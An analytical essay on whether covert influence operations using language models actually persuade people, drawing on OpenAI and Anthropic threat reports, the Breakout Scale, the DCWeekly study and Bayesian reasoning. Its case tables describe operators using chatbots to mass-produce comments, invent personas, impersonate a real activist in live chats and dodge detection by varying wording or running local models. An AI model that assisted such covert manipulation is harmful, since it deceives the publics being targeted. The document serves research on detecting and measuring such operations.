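# Is mass persuasion by language models already happening? How to judge from weak evidence

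## What is being asked, and the tools for answering it

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign publics and their own citizens, and some pay marketing firms to do the work. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write fluent prose on request. Almost anyone has been able to use one since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people have expected propagandists to use them for secret mass persuasion. Investigators have since exposed many operations that used language models. Most had small audiences, and people disagree about whether that means the danger is small or only hard to see.

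### How influence operations work

In a review for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) of the terms then in use, Alicia Wanless and James Pamment found that industry, government and the media had no common vocabulary for influence operations. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whoever runs it and whether or not the message is true. A true story counts if invented people spread it. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) emphasizes concealment. It covers deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by actors who hide their identity or intentions.

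Some operators want to stir up people who already agree with them, or distract an audience from a story that hurts them, rather than change minds. In 2016 staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues count this among the few cases with a traceable result, because neither crowd would have gathered without the agency. They also cite the Soviet campaign of the 1980s that blamed the US government for creating HIV in a laboratory. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed the story, but a survey of that kind cannot show how much of the belief came from the Soviet campaign and how much from other sources of distrust.

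Writing was long a bottleneck for influence operations. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran a news site called Inside Syria Media Center under the bylines of invented reporters. Their articles began to plagiarise one another. An editor who had received one of the articles asked about it, and the odd reply prompted a closer look that exposed the site. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelance journalists, who looked into their employer and exposed that operation too. Networks of automated accounts posted the same text repeatedly, and platforms learned to search for the repetition.

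### What a language model could add

The most obvious gain is cheaper text, and Goldstein and colleagues give a simple calculation for it. Let *w* be the hourly wage of a propagandist, *h* the number of posts that person can write in an hour, and *r* the number of machine-written posts the same person can check in an hour. Let *p* be the share of machine-written posts that are good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one. Writing *n* posts by hand costs *n* × *w* / *h*. Getting *n* usable posts from a model means generating and checking *n* / *p* of them, which costs (*n* / *p*) × (*w* / *r* + *c*). Once *c* is negligible next to wages, the model is cheaper whenever

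*r* / *h* > 1 / *p*

If one post in five is usable, the operator saves money as long as a person can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Someone who can write 10 posts an hour or check 100 would get 20 usable posts an hour by checking, twice as many as by writing, for the same wage. As the usable share *p* rises towards 1, the output from checking in this example rises towards ten times the output from writing.

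Language models also help operators write fluently in foreign languages. Investigators have often recognised foreign operators by small slips, such as a misused idiom or a backtick in place of an apostrophe, and a model makes fewer of them. It can also give each of many invented personas its own wording, so that a small group looks like a crowd and searches for repeated text find nothing. Early trials suggested that readers would not notice. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early model, to a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Researchers later sent 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and half by students. On some topics the legislators replied slightly less often to GPT-3's emails than to the students', and on others the reply rates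 did not detectably differ.

Live conversation would be new to mass persuasion. A chatbot could hold separate, personal conversations with any number of people at once and respond to each person's objections, whereas a human propagandist can argue with only a handful.

None of this puts the text in front of anyone. Even with a model that writes a thousand comments in an hour, an operator still needs accounts that people follow, a website that people visit or an editor willing to publish.

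### From the forecast to the first report

The 2023 paper by Goldstein and colleagues grew out of an October 2021 workshop that OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research centre held with 30 experts. Goldstein and colleagues had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations. They were much less sure how operators would use them, described their work as speculative, and listed unknowns that could change the outcome. One unknown was when easy tools for generating text would become available to the public, which had already happened with the release of ChatGPT about two months before the paper appeared.

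The public worry was larger and less careful. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that 3.7 billion eligible voters in 72 countries had the chance to vote that year, and that many people feared AI-generated falsehoods would overwhelm the process. In a Pew survey that autumn, nearly eight times as many Americans expected AI to be used mostly for bad purposes in the election as expected it to be used mostly for good ones. US intelligence officials had declassified reports on foreign operators already experimenting with the technology. The US presidential contest was supposed to be the "first AI election", as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls.

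OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) was the first detailed look at the problem from inside an AI company. Over three months, OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to five operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one run by a commercial firm in Israel. The operators had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text, invent biographies for fake accounts, and fix computer code. OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread, from 1 (one platform with no real audience) to 6 (serious real-world consequences). None scored above 2, which means activity on several platforms without spreading to real communities. One of the Russian networks, which OpenAI nicknamed Bad Grammar, scored 1.

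OpenAI separated authentic engagement, meaning views, replies or shares by real people outside the operation, from engagement the operators had faked. For example, the Israeli firm's accounts posted short texts about the war in Gaza on Instagram and X, and other accounts under the same control replied with more generated text, so that a passer-by would have seen a discussion. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation and had devised the Breakout Scale years earlier, told NPR that such operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". He also warned, in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, that operations which fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is watching.

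Later findings that year followed the same pattern. In August OpenAI banned accounts that Iranian operators had used to write about the US presidential campaign and other topics, and it reported no sign of a meaningful audience (*Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, 2024). By October it had counted more than 20 influence operations and other deceptive networks that year (*An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI*, 2024). *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), a survey of the year for the Munich Security Conference, judged AI-enabled disinformation less common and less consequential than widely expected. OpenAI and others have continued to catch operations since. In October 2026 OpenAI described an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them.

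### Five claims in one

The claim that mass persuasion by language models is already happening may mean any of five things. *Use* means that operators use language models, and *scale* means that they do so in bulk. *Reach* means that many real people see the output. *Effect* means that the output changes opinions or behaviour, and *added effect* means that it changes them more than the same operators would have without the models. Each of these, if true, should leave different evidence.

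| Claim | What one would expect to observe if it were true | What OpenAI found for its five operations in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Accounts at AI companies that draft an operation's posts; stray messages from a model in published text | All five used its models, and Bad Grammar posted the model's refusals as comments |
| Scale | Very many differently worded texts that trace back to one small group | Large volumes of short comments from several of the five, mixed with hand-written posts and copied memes |
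| Reach | Replies and shares from people outside the operation; pickup by journalists, influencers or politicians | No score above 2 on the Breakout Scale |
| Effect | A difference in opinion or conduct between people who saw the material and similar people who did not | No measurement |
| Added effect | A larger change than the operators achieved before they had models, or than they would achieve without them | No meaningful gain in audience from the models; no measurement of persuasion |

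Researchers often treat reach as evidence of effect because clicks and shares are easy to count. Goldstein and colleagues call such figures inadequate measures of influence, since a person may share a post to mock it or read one without changing an opinion. Testing for an effect requires a comparison group. In a study that Goldstein and colleagues cite, Christopher Bail and colleagues compared American Twitter users who had interacted with the Internet Research Agency's accounts in late 2017 with users who had not. They found no substantial difference in how the two groups' political attitudes changed. The comparison leaves out people who saw the posts but did not respond.

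Added effect is even harder to measure, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the model. Suppose an operation changes the minds of 1,100 people with a model's help and would have changed 1,000 without it. The effect is 1,100 and the added effect is 100. If the operators had instead used the model to produce the same output with half the writers, the added effect would be zero, although they would have saved money. Some of what OpenAI saw looks like this second case. Operators asked its models to translate text, summarise posts and replace double quotation marks with single ones in lists. If a group could not have afforded an operation without a model, any effect it has is all added effect.

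The claims also depend on one another. Added effect requires both use and effect, and effect requires at least some reach. Bulk is optional, since one false story in a trusted newspaper may have more effect than a million comments that nobody reads. A reader can therefore be nearly certain of use and still doubt that there is any added effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 99% sure operators use models, and gives reach a 50% chance if they do, effect a 40% chance if the material reaches many people, and added effect a 50% chance if there is an effect. The chance that all four claims hold is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 10%.

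A person who calls AI persuasion "already visible" can be right that it is being used, even though its added effect remains unproven. News reports often cover both the use and the uncertainty about its effect. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) described how operators from the three countries had used ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to plan large propaganda campaigns. Drozdiak also noted that the possible effect on the November 2026 congressional elections was difficult to determine, in part because an operation may target a broad issue, such as support for Ukraine, rather than a particular race.

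### Covert operations and open campaigning

Much of the AI-made political material that voters see comes from people who operate openly. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identifies at least 164 American political ads that AI tools had generated or enhanced by 4 September 2026, with just under $80 million spent on them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the project's count had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project's researchers consider even the higher figure too low, because AI is hard to detect in a finished ad.

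The Texas Senate race of 2026 had examples of both kinds. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads that used AI-generated content to mock the Democratic candidate, James Talarico. One that PolitiFact examined showed a lifelike Talarico making remarks in scenes that never took place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* centres on a fake video from October, in which a source linked to Russia accused Talarico of misconduct. The ads misled viewers about what Talarico had said and done, but the group put its name to them. Only the video was part of an influence operation, meaning a campaign that hides who is behind it.

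Openly sponsored and covert campaigns leave different evidence. Advertisers leave invoices, sponsors' names and copies of the ads, so researchers can estimate how many ads there were and look for an effect. They can study only the covert operations that somebody caught. After the elections, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). If the headline is right, it counts against a large effect from openly sponsored AI advertising. It bears only loosely on covert operations, which are designed to keep the audience from discounting a message because of who sent it. The $137 million of open spending also doesn't show that covert persuasion is widespread.

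### Changing an estimate by odds

Most of the evidence on reach, effect and added effect is incomplete, so a reader needs a way to decide how much each piece should change their opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for revising a belief, provides one, and it is easiest to use with odds.

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance of truth for every four of falsehood, which is a probability of 1 in 5, or 20%. The *starting odds* are how likely a claim is against its denial before one counts the evidence at hand. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is a single multiplication:

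new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

If a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, a piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. The claim is still more likely false than true, even though the evidence favours it.

A count shows why this works. Imagine 100 claims of the same kind, of which 20 are true and 80 are false. Suppose evidence of this sort turns up for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. That makes 12 true claims and 16 false ones, so 43% of the claims with such evidence are true. If the rates were 30% and 10%, the counts would be 6 and 8 and the answer would still be 43%, because only the ratio between the rates matters. People often make the mistake of asking only how well a piece of evidence fits the claim, and not also how often they would see it if the claim were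 false.

*Weak evidence* has a likelihood ratio near 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 1.2 would raise the probability of the claim above from 20% to 23%. A ratio below 1 counts against a claim. For example, evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true lowers the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 12, or a probability of about 8%.

The same discovery can be strong evidence for one of the five claims and weak evidence for another. Suppose an AI company catches Russian operators writing posts with its chatbot. This is almost conclusive evidence for the claim of use but very weak evidence for the claim of effect, because operators would try a cheap new tool whether or not it worked. If the chance of such a catch were 95% if these operations change opinions and 90% if they don't, the ratio would be about 1.06, and a reader who thought an effect was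 20% likely would raise that estimate to 21%. Even a hundred accurate headlines about use could leave that estimate almost unchanged.

Both numbers in the multiplication are judgements. The starting odds for an effect depend on how one reads earlier research. A literature review that Goldstein and colleagues cite found strong evidence that long mass-media campaigns change beliefs and votes, but much thinner evidence for social media. Someone who takes the mass media as the better guide might start at even odds, and evidence with a ratio of 3 would move them to 3 to 1, or 75%. With the same evidence and equally correct arithmetic, someone who started at 1 to 4 would reach 3 to 4, or 43%. If this second person could defend any ratio between 2 and 5, they should report a range from 33% to 56%.

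Much of the argument about AI persuasion is over the likelihood ratio for the observation that nobody has publicly documented a large change in opinion from a covert operation run with language models. The ratio depends on how likely such a change would have been to be discovered if it had happened. That is uncertain, because the security researcher Olejnik (2026) writes in *Weaponising AI* that he knows of no state agency or platform that systematically identifies large operations of this kind. Some people lower their estimate that mass persuasion is happening because many have looked for a large effect over several years and found none, while others barely change theirs because they think a good operation would go unseen.

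## Reading the record of operations that were caught

Most public evidence about influence operations that use language models comes from the companies that make the models. OpenAI has published reports on such operations, and Anthropic described nine in a September 2026 report. Both companies can read what operators typed into their chatbots and what the chatbots replied, which no outside researcher can. They know much less about what happened to the text after operators copied it out, so their reports are better evidence of use and scale than of reach or effect.

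### How to read a threat report

OpenAI's longer reports describe each case under four headings: actor, behaviour, completions and impact. The completions heading covers the content, meaning the text the model returned. The No Bell case, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has typical evidence under each heading.

The actor is whoever held the banned accounts. Investigators infer who that was from location, working hours and the language of the prompts. In No Bell, a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted Russian-language instructions from a manager. OpenAI did not name an employer.

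Behaviour means what the user did with the model and where the output appeared. This user produced Facebook posts and long articles about African politics, and investigators searched the web for the same text. They found it on Facebook pages posing as African news outlets, and on real African news sites under the byline of a Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Norwegian research databases have no record of him, and his portrait matches that of a law student in St Petersburg. One article on a Ghanaian site was garbled because someone had deleted ChatGPT's dashes.

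The content praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, an idea the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

OpenAI judges impact mostly from public information. One of the Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. OpenAI gave no readership figures for the articles.

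The evidence on actor, behaviour and content is strong because text in the company's own logs matches text on the public web. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), an OpenAI investigator said that the company could not have connected a set of tweets with a set of web articles without seeing how the operators used AI. Evidence on impact has no such match to support it. Anthropic writes that its view of an operation ends once the operation is live, after which it relies on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting.

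### The Breakout Scale, level by level

The impact part of a report usually includes a rating on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo (2020) proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* to help investigators compare operations that are still running. He thought it impractical to measure changes of opinion at that stage, because it would take polls before, during and after the campaign, investigators rarely know what the operators want, and many other things affect what people think about a war or an election. Reach is easier to follow, because material leaves traces as it passes from one community to another. Nimmo calls it a breakout when a message spreads, without the operators' help, from the place where they planted it to a new community.

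| Category | Rule | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and no spread beyond the community where the operators planted the material | A burst of 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within a couple of hours |
| 2 | Either one platform with spread to new communities, or several platforms without it | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms, whose posts drew reactions only from one another |
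| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to new communities on more than one | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the material | A false story from an Iranian operation about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake |
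| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the material calls for violence | Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

The categories rank operations but don't measure amounts such as audience size. A story on one small radio station can reach Category 4, while a post seen by a million like-minded people on one platform stays in Category 1. Hostile attention counts too, because an article that debunks a story also carries it to new readers.

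Even Category 6 does not require an operation to succeed. Nimmo puts the two Houston rallies of 2016 in that category because the invitation encouraged people to bring firearms, although fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came. He first considered the rallies a success, but later decided that nobody could tell whether they had succeeded without knowing what the operators wanted.

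With Nimmo leading investigations at OpenAI, the company's raters should know the scale well, but they are rating their own employer's cases.

### Twelve cases from 2026

The table lists No Bell and eleven other cases. They come from the February report, Anthropic's report, and three OpenAI reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June; an August report on a Russian campaign; and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October. The October ratings appear in Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

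| Report | Operation and actor | Use of the model | Known audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Trolling Stone: Russian speakers and a for-hire operator in Pakistan, defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles in Spanish, and comments on them | A few hundred followers per Facebook page; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| OpenAI, February | No Bell: a user probably in Russia | Articles and posts on African politics | Up to 3,000 followers per Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
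| OpenAI, February | Fish Food: users linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | Posts and batches of comments for X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | Top of 3 |
| OpenAI, June | Data Center Bandwagon: probably a Chinese company working for provincial governments | Comments and images blaming data centres for electricity prices | Little authentic engagement | No separate rating |
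| OpenAI, June | Tech and Tariffs: users probably in China | Comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| OpenAI, August | International Burke Institute: a supposed expert community promoted from Russia | Promotional social media posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Anthropic, September | Kenya: one domestic operator | Batches of exactly 50 tweets, most of them praising a minister | No real people, as far as Anthropic could find | 1 |
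| Anthropic, September | A network directed from the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood | Briefings, profiles of politicians, testimony for a UN council | About 300 fake accounts; audience unconfirmed | 3 |
| Anthropic, September | A network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonation of an activist in live chats; Instagram posts | Engagement unconfirmed | 2 |
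| Anthropic, September | Central African Republic: a Russian-speaking operator working with a local radio station | Scripts, staff contracts, talking points | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 |
| OpenAI, October | Dark Clark: Russian operators in Latin America | Mainly internal reports | Fact-checks and government denials | 5 |
| OpenAI, October | Bogus Bylines: an Iranian operation with invented journalists | Articles for news outlets, and comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, with few reactions | 4 |

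The operations with the highest ratings reached people through media that already had an audience. The one in the Central African Republic used Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. The operator used Claude to write pro-Russian scripts, draft contracts requiring staff to be loyal to Russia, and score the staff's articles. Across its nine cases, Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the material.

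Dark Clark has the highest rating, and language models wrote little of what its audience saw. Its operators controlled a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman, Mia Clark, and its employees in Latin America apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government denied. But in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators making campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They mostly used the models to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds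 that the model also helped with fake leaked documents, and that the unwitting staff did much of the center's published research themselves.

The Burke Institute is similar on a smaller scale. Its operators used ChatGPT for promotional posts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere on the internet. A Breakout rating covers the whole operation, so readers can't use it to judge how much of the spread was due to the model.

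AI-written comments did worse than articles and broadcasts. In Trolling Stone, most of the comments were replies to the operation's own articles. The main exception was a set of complaints to Rolling Stone's Argentine edition, which had reported on the case. The operators posted the complaints under the magazine's music items, and one reply was "eh????".

Raters also apply the scale differently. Nimmo's Category 4 requires a newspaper, magazine or broadcaster to carry the material in its main form of publication. OpenAI gave low Category 4 ratings for articles on news websites, some of which may not meet that test. Anthropic put the Emirati network in Category 3 because it ran across several platforms. It gave the same rating to a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos. Under Nimmo's rule, an operation that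 ran on several platforms without a breakout would be Category 2. A one-category difference between two companies' cases may therefore reflect only how each company applies the scale.

Some operations do not need a wide audience, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses this limitation of the scale. Members of the MEK-linked network had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Public view counts would not show whether those conversations changed anyone's mind.

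### One prompt, six tweets

Fish Food includes the closest thing to an experiment in these reports. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for tweets and got seven from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827.

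This is a natural comparison, because all six tweets came from the same model and prompt while the accounts' follower counts differed. The model and prompt therefore can't explain the gap in views. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 730. If views rose in proportion to followers, the difference in followers would explain all but a factor of about 3.6. The large account got one view for every four followers, and the small one got one for every 14 or 15.

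OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely to have determined the views than "the AI nature of the content". The comparison supports the view that followers matter, but it can't test whether AI authorship does, because AI wrote all six tweets. A human propagandist's tweets from the same accounts might have drawn twice as many views, or half as many.

The evidence is also limited because the operators may have given the best tweet to the largest account, and because OpenAI published follower counts only for the two extremes. View counts don't distinguish real readers from accounts inside the operation.

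Even so, the case suggests that Rybar's reach came mostly from followers it already had, including about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. A language model could add to such a group's effect only by letting its writers do something they could not do before, such as post fluently in more languages.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly is a rare case in which one operation can be compared with and without a language model. The website posed as an American news outlet and listed invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had copied nearly all of its posts before the exposure, and in *Generative propaganda* (2025) they studied 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

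The site switched to AI on or about 20 September 2023. Until then it copied stories nearly word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American opinion site. After the switch the wording was new, but many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story another outlet had published that day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others ended with notes from the model about its instructions, for example that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

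After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the gain. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

The site also covered a wider range of subjects. It began to draw on Fox News and Russian state media, which the model could translate and rewrite with the slant the operators wanted. Wack and colleagues scored each article by how many topics it mixed, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site also published more about guns and crime, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have planned these changes, or they may have been a side effect of the new method.

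To compare persuasiveness, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Respondents read an article, rated their agreement with its main point from 1 to 5, and rated the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI-written ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

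The operators therefore got more than twice as much text with no detectable loss of persuasiveness per article. Total persuasion also depends on how many people read the articles, and the study has no readership figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site went from 100 articles a day to 240, and that each article had originally found 10 readers. If each new article also found 10, daily readings rose from 1,000 to 2,400, and any effect could have risen with them. If the same 1,000 readings were spread over 240 articles, the added effect was probably close to zero. Survey participants also read what the researchers gave them, whereas DCWeekly had to attract its readers.

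Wack and colleagues think the AI-written articles served mainly to make the site look real when it ran its planted stories, so the articles may not have been meant to persuade anyone. The planted stories were more than a dozen careful fictions, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim on social media, which would meet Nimmo's rule for Category 5. The survey used a random sample of the site's war coverage, so it probably tested the AI-written articles more than the planted stories.

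The study does not show that AI-written articles were a better backdrop for false stories than the copied articles used before September 2023. A better backdrop could still help a false story pass as news, and neither a count of articles nor a survey about single articles would detect this.

### Where the record misleads

The companies choose which cases to publish. According to Johnson, few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2, yet six of the seven OpenAI ratings in the table are 3 or higher. Suppose a company stops 100 operations, 10 of which reached Category 3 or higher, and publishes those 10 along with 10 of the others. Half of the published cases would then be rated 3 or higher, compared with 10% of all the operations it stopped. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many operations the company stopped in total.

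Comparisons over time have the same problem. None of OpenAI's first five cases in May 2024 rose above Category 2, but in October 2026 it reported a Category 4 and a Category 5. Operators may have become more successful, or OpenAI may now write up a more selective set of cases or apply the scale more generously.

Many figures on results come from the operators, who were often reporting to a boss or a customer. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Turkish technology company sold a platform with about a thousand fake accounts for manipulating Malaysian politics. Its dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for a single senior official. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and the platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. OpenAI likewise could not prove or disprove everything in the status reports on China's "cyber special operations" that one user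 asked ChatGPT to polish. The Bolivian government's denial is better evidence because it does not depend on anything the operators wrote.

OpenAI's interests are most obvious in the June report. Data Center Bandwagon attacked the construction of data centres, which OpenAI needs. Accounts connected with Tech and Tariffs claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI calls entirely false. The company would benefit if Americans associated opposition to data centres with Beijing, although it acknowledges that the operators exploited existing public concerns.

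OpenAI's evidence is also weaker for the accounts that made the data claims. None of them appeared to have posted text from its models. The company inferred the connection from reposts and from accounts in both groups quoting the same tweet within a few hours. But it seems unlikely that OpenAI was set on exaggerating the threat, since it gave Tech and Tariffs the lowest possible rating and found no meaningful breakout in either campaign.

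Developers also have a reason to play down how much their products help these operations. OpenAI, for example, benefits from finding that AI-written text was not the decisive factor, because it sells the tools that produce such text.

Outside confirmation reduces these worries for some parts of a case. Meta supplied the lead for No Bell, and investigators at All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about the Central African operation. In *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that researchers listed by the Burke Institute denied any affiliation with it. Their denials support OpenAI's account of the deception, but they are not evidence of who ran the operation or how many people it reached.

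### What the record supports, claim by claim

It is beyond reasonable doubt that influence operations have used language models. Two competing companies have matched texts in their logs with posts on the web, and academics without access to any company's logs found notes that a model had left in text on DCWeekly.

The evidence for scale is nearly as good. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles. Anthropic found that most of the articles got little engagement from real people. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 stories.

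Some operations did reach real audiences. In Trolling Stone and No Bell, news outlets published articles that a model had written or edited, so the text that reached readers was at least partly AI-written. But human propagandists were placing articles under false bylines before language models existed, and nobody has shown that the same editors would have turned down articles written by people.

None of the company reports measured a change in opinion among an operation's audience. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The best evidence that AI made an operation more effective is that DCWeekly published more while staying about as persuasive, which matters only if more people read the site.

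How much this record should lower an estimate of effect depends on how likely investigators were to catch a successful operation. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that covert operations using language models are changing opinions on a large scale. Suppose also that a record like this one, with mostly small audiences, had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is false and a 60% chance if it is true, because investigators could have missed the successful operations. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, and the estimate falls from 20% to 14%. If investigators would almost certainly have caught a successful operation, the 60% might be 10% instead, and the estimate would fall to about 3%.

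## Estimating how many operations go unseen

The less likely operations are to be detected, the less a record of small audiences counts against mass persuasion. The *detection probability*, *d*, is the chance that somebody would publicly expose an operation of a given kind within a stated period if it existed. The *blind spot share*, *b*, is the share of all operations that present methods would never expose, however long anyone looked. We can't estimate either number from a list of caught operations, because the list leaves out the missed ones. Better evidence comes from operations that the public learned about in some other way, and from tests in which researchers planted the operation themselves.

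### Who can see what

No single observer sees a whole operation.

| Observer | What they see | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of a hosted model | Prompts and answers on its own models | Work done with other models; most of what happens to the text afterwards |
| A social media platform | Accounts, logins, posting times and deleted posts on its own site | Prompts; activity on other sites |
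| Outside researchers and journalists | Public posts and websites; sometimes leaked documents | Logins, prompts and private messages |

Anyone can download an open-weight model. If operators run one on their own computers, nobody outside the operation, including the model's developer, can see their prompts. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes the reports by technology firms and independent monitors as "a glimpse" of how foreign operators are changing their tactics.

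Even when investigators expose an operation, they may not find out that it used AI. A platform, for example, may remove a network of fake accounts without knowing who or what wrote the posts. If investigators expose 60% of the operations that use language models and recognise the AI in half of those, the public learns of only 30% of all such operations as AI operations. Measuring an operation's effect is harder still, and none of the observers in the table routinely does it.

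### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The plan included hostile comments, complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

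OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtags, which were listed in the status report, and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. None appeared to have been generated by OpenAI's models. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. The search probably missed part of the campaign, because the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

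The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and had ChatGPT edit regular reports on it. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams had reportedly tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If this is true, OpenAI learned about the programme only because one official preferred to edit with ChatGPT rather than a local model, which would have left no prompts for OpenAI to find.

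The reports also contain a rare figure on results. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Operators usually have reason to exaggerate their success to a superior, so this poor figure is more believable than a flattering one would be.

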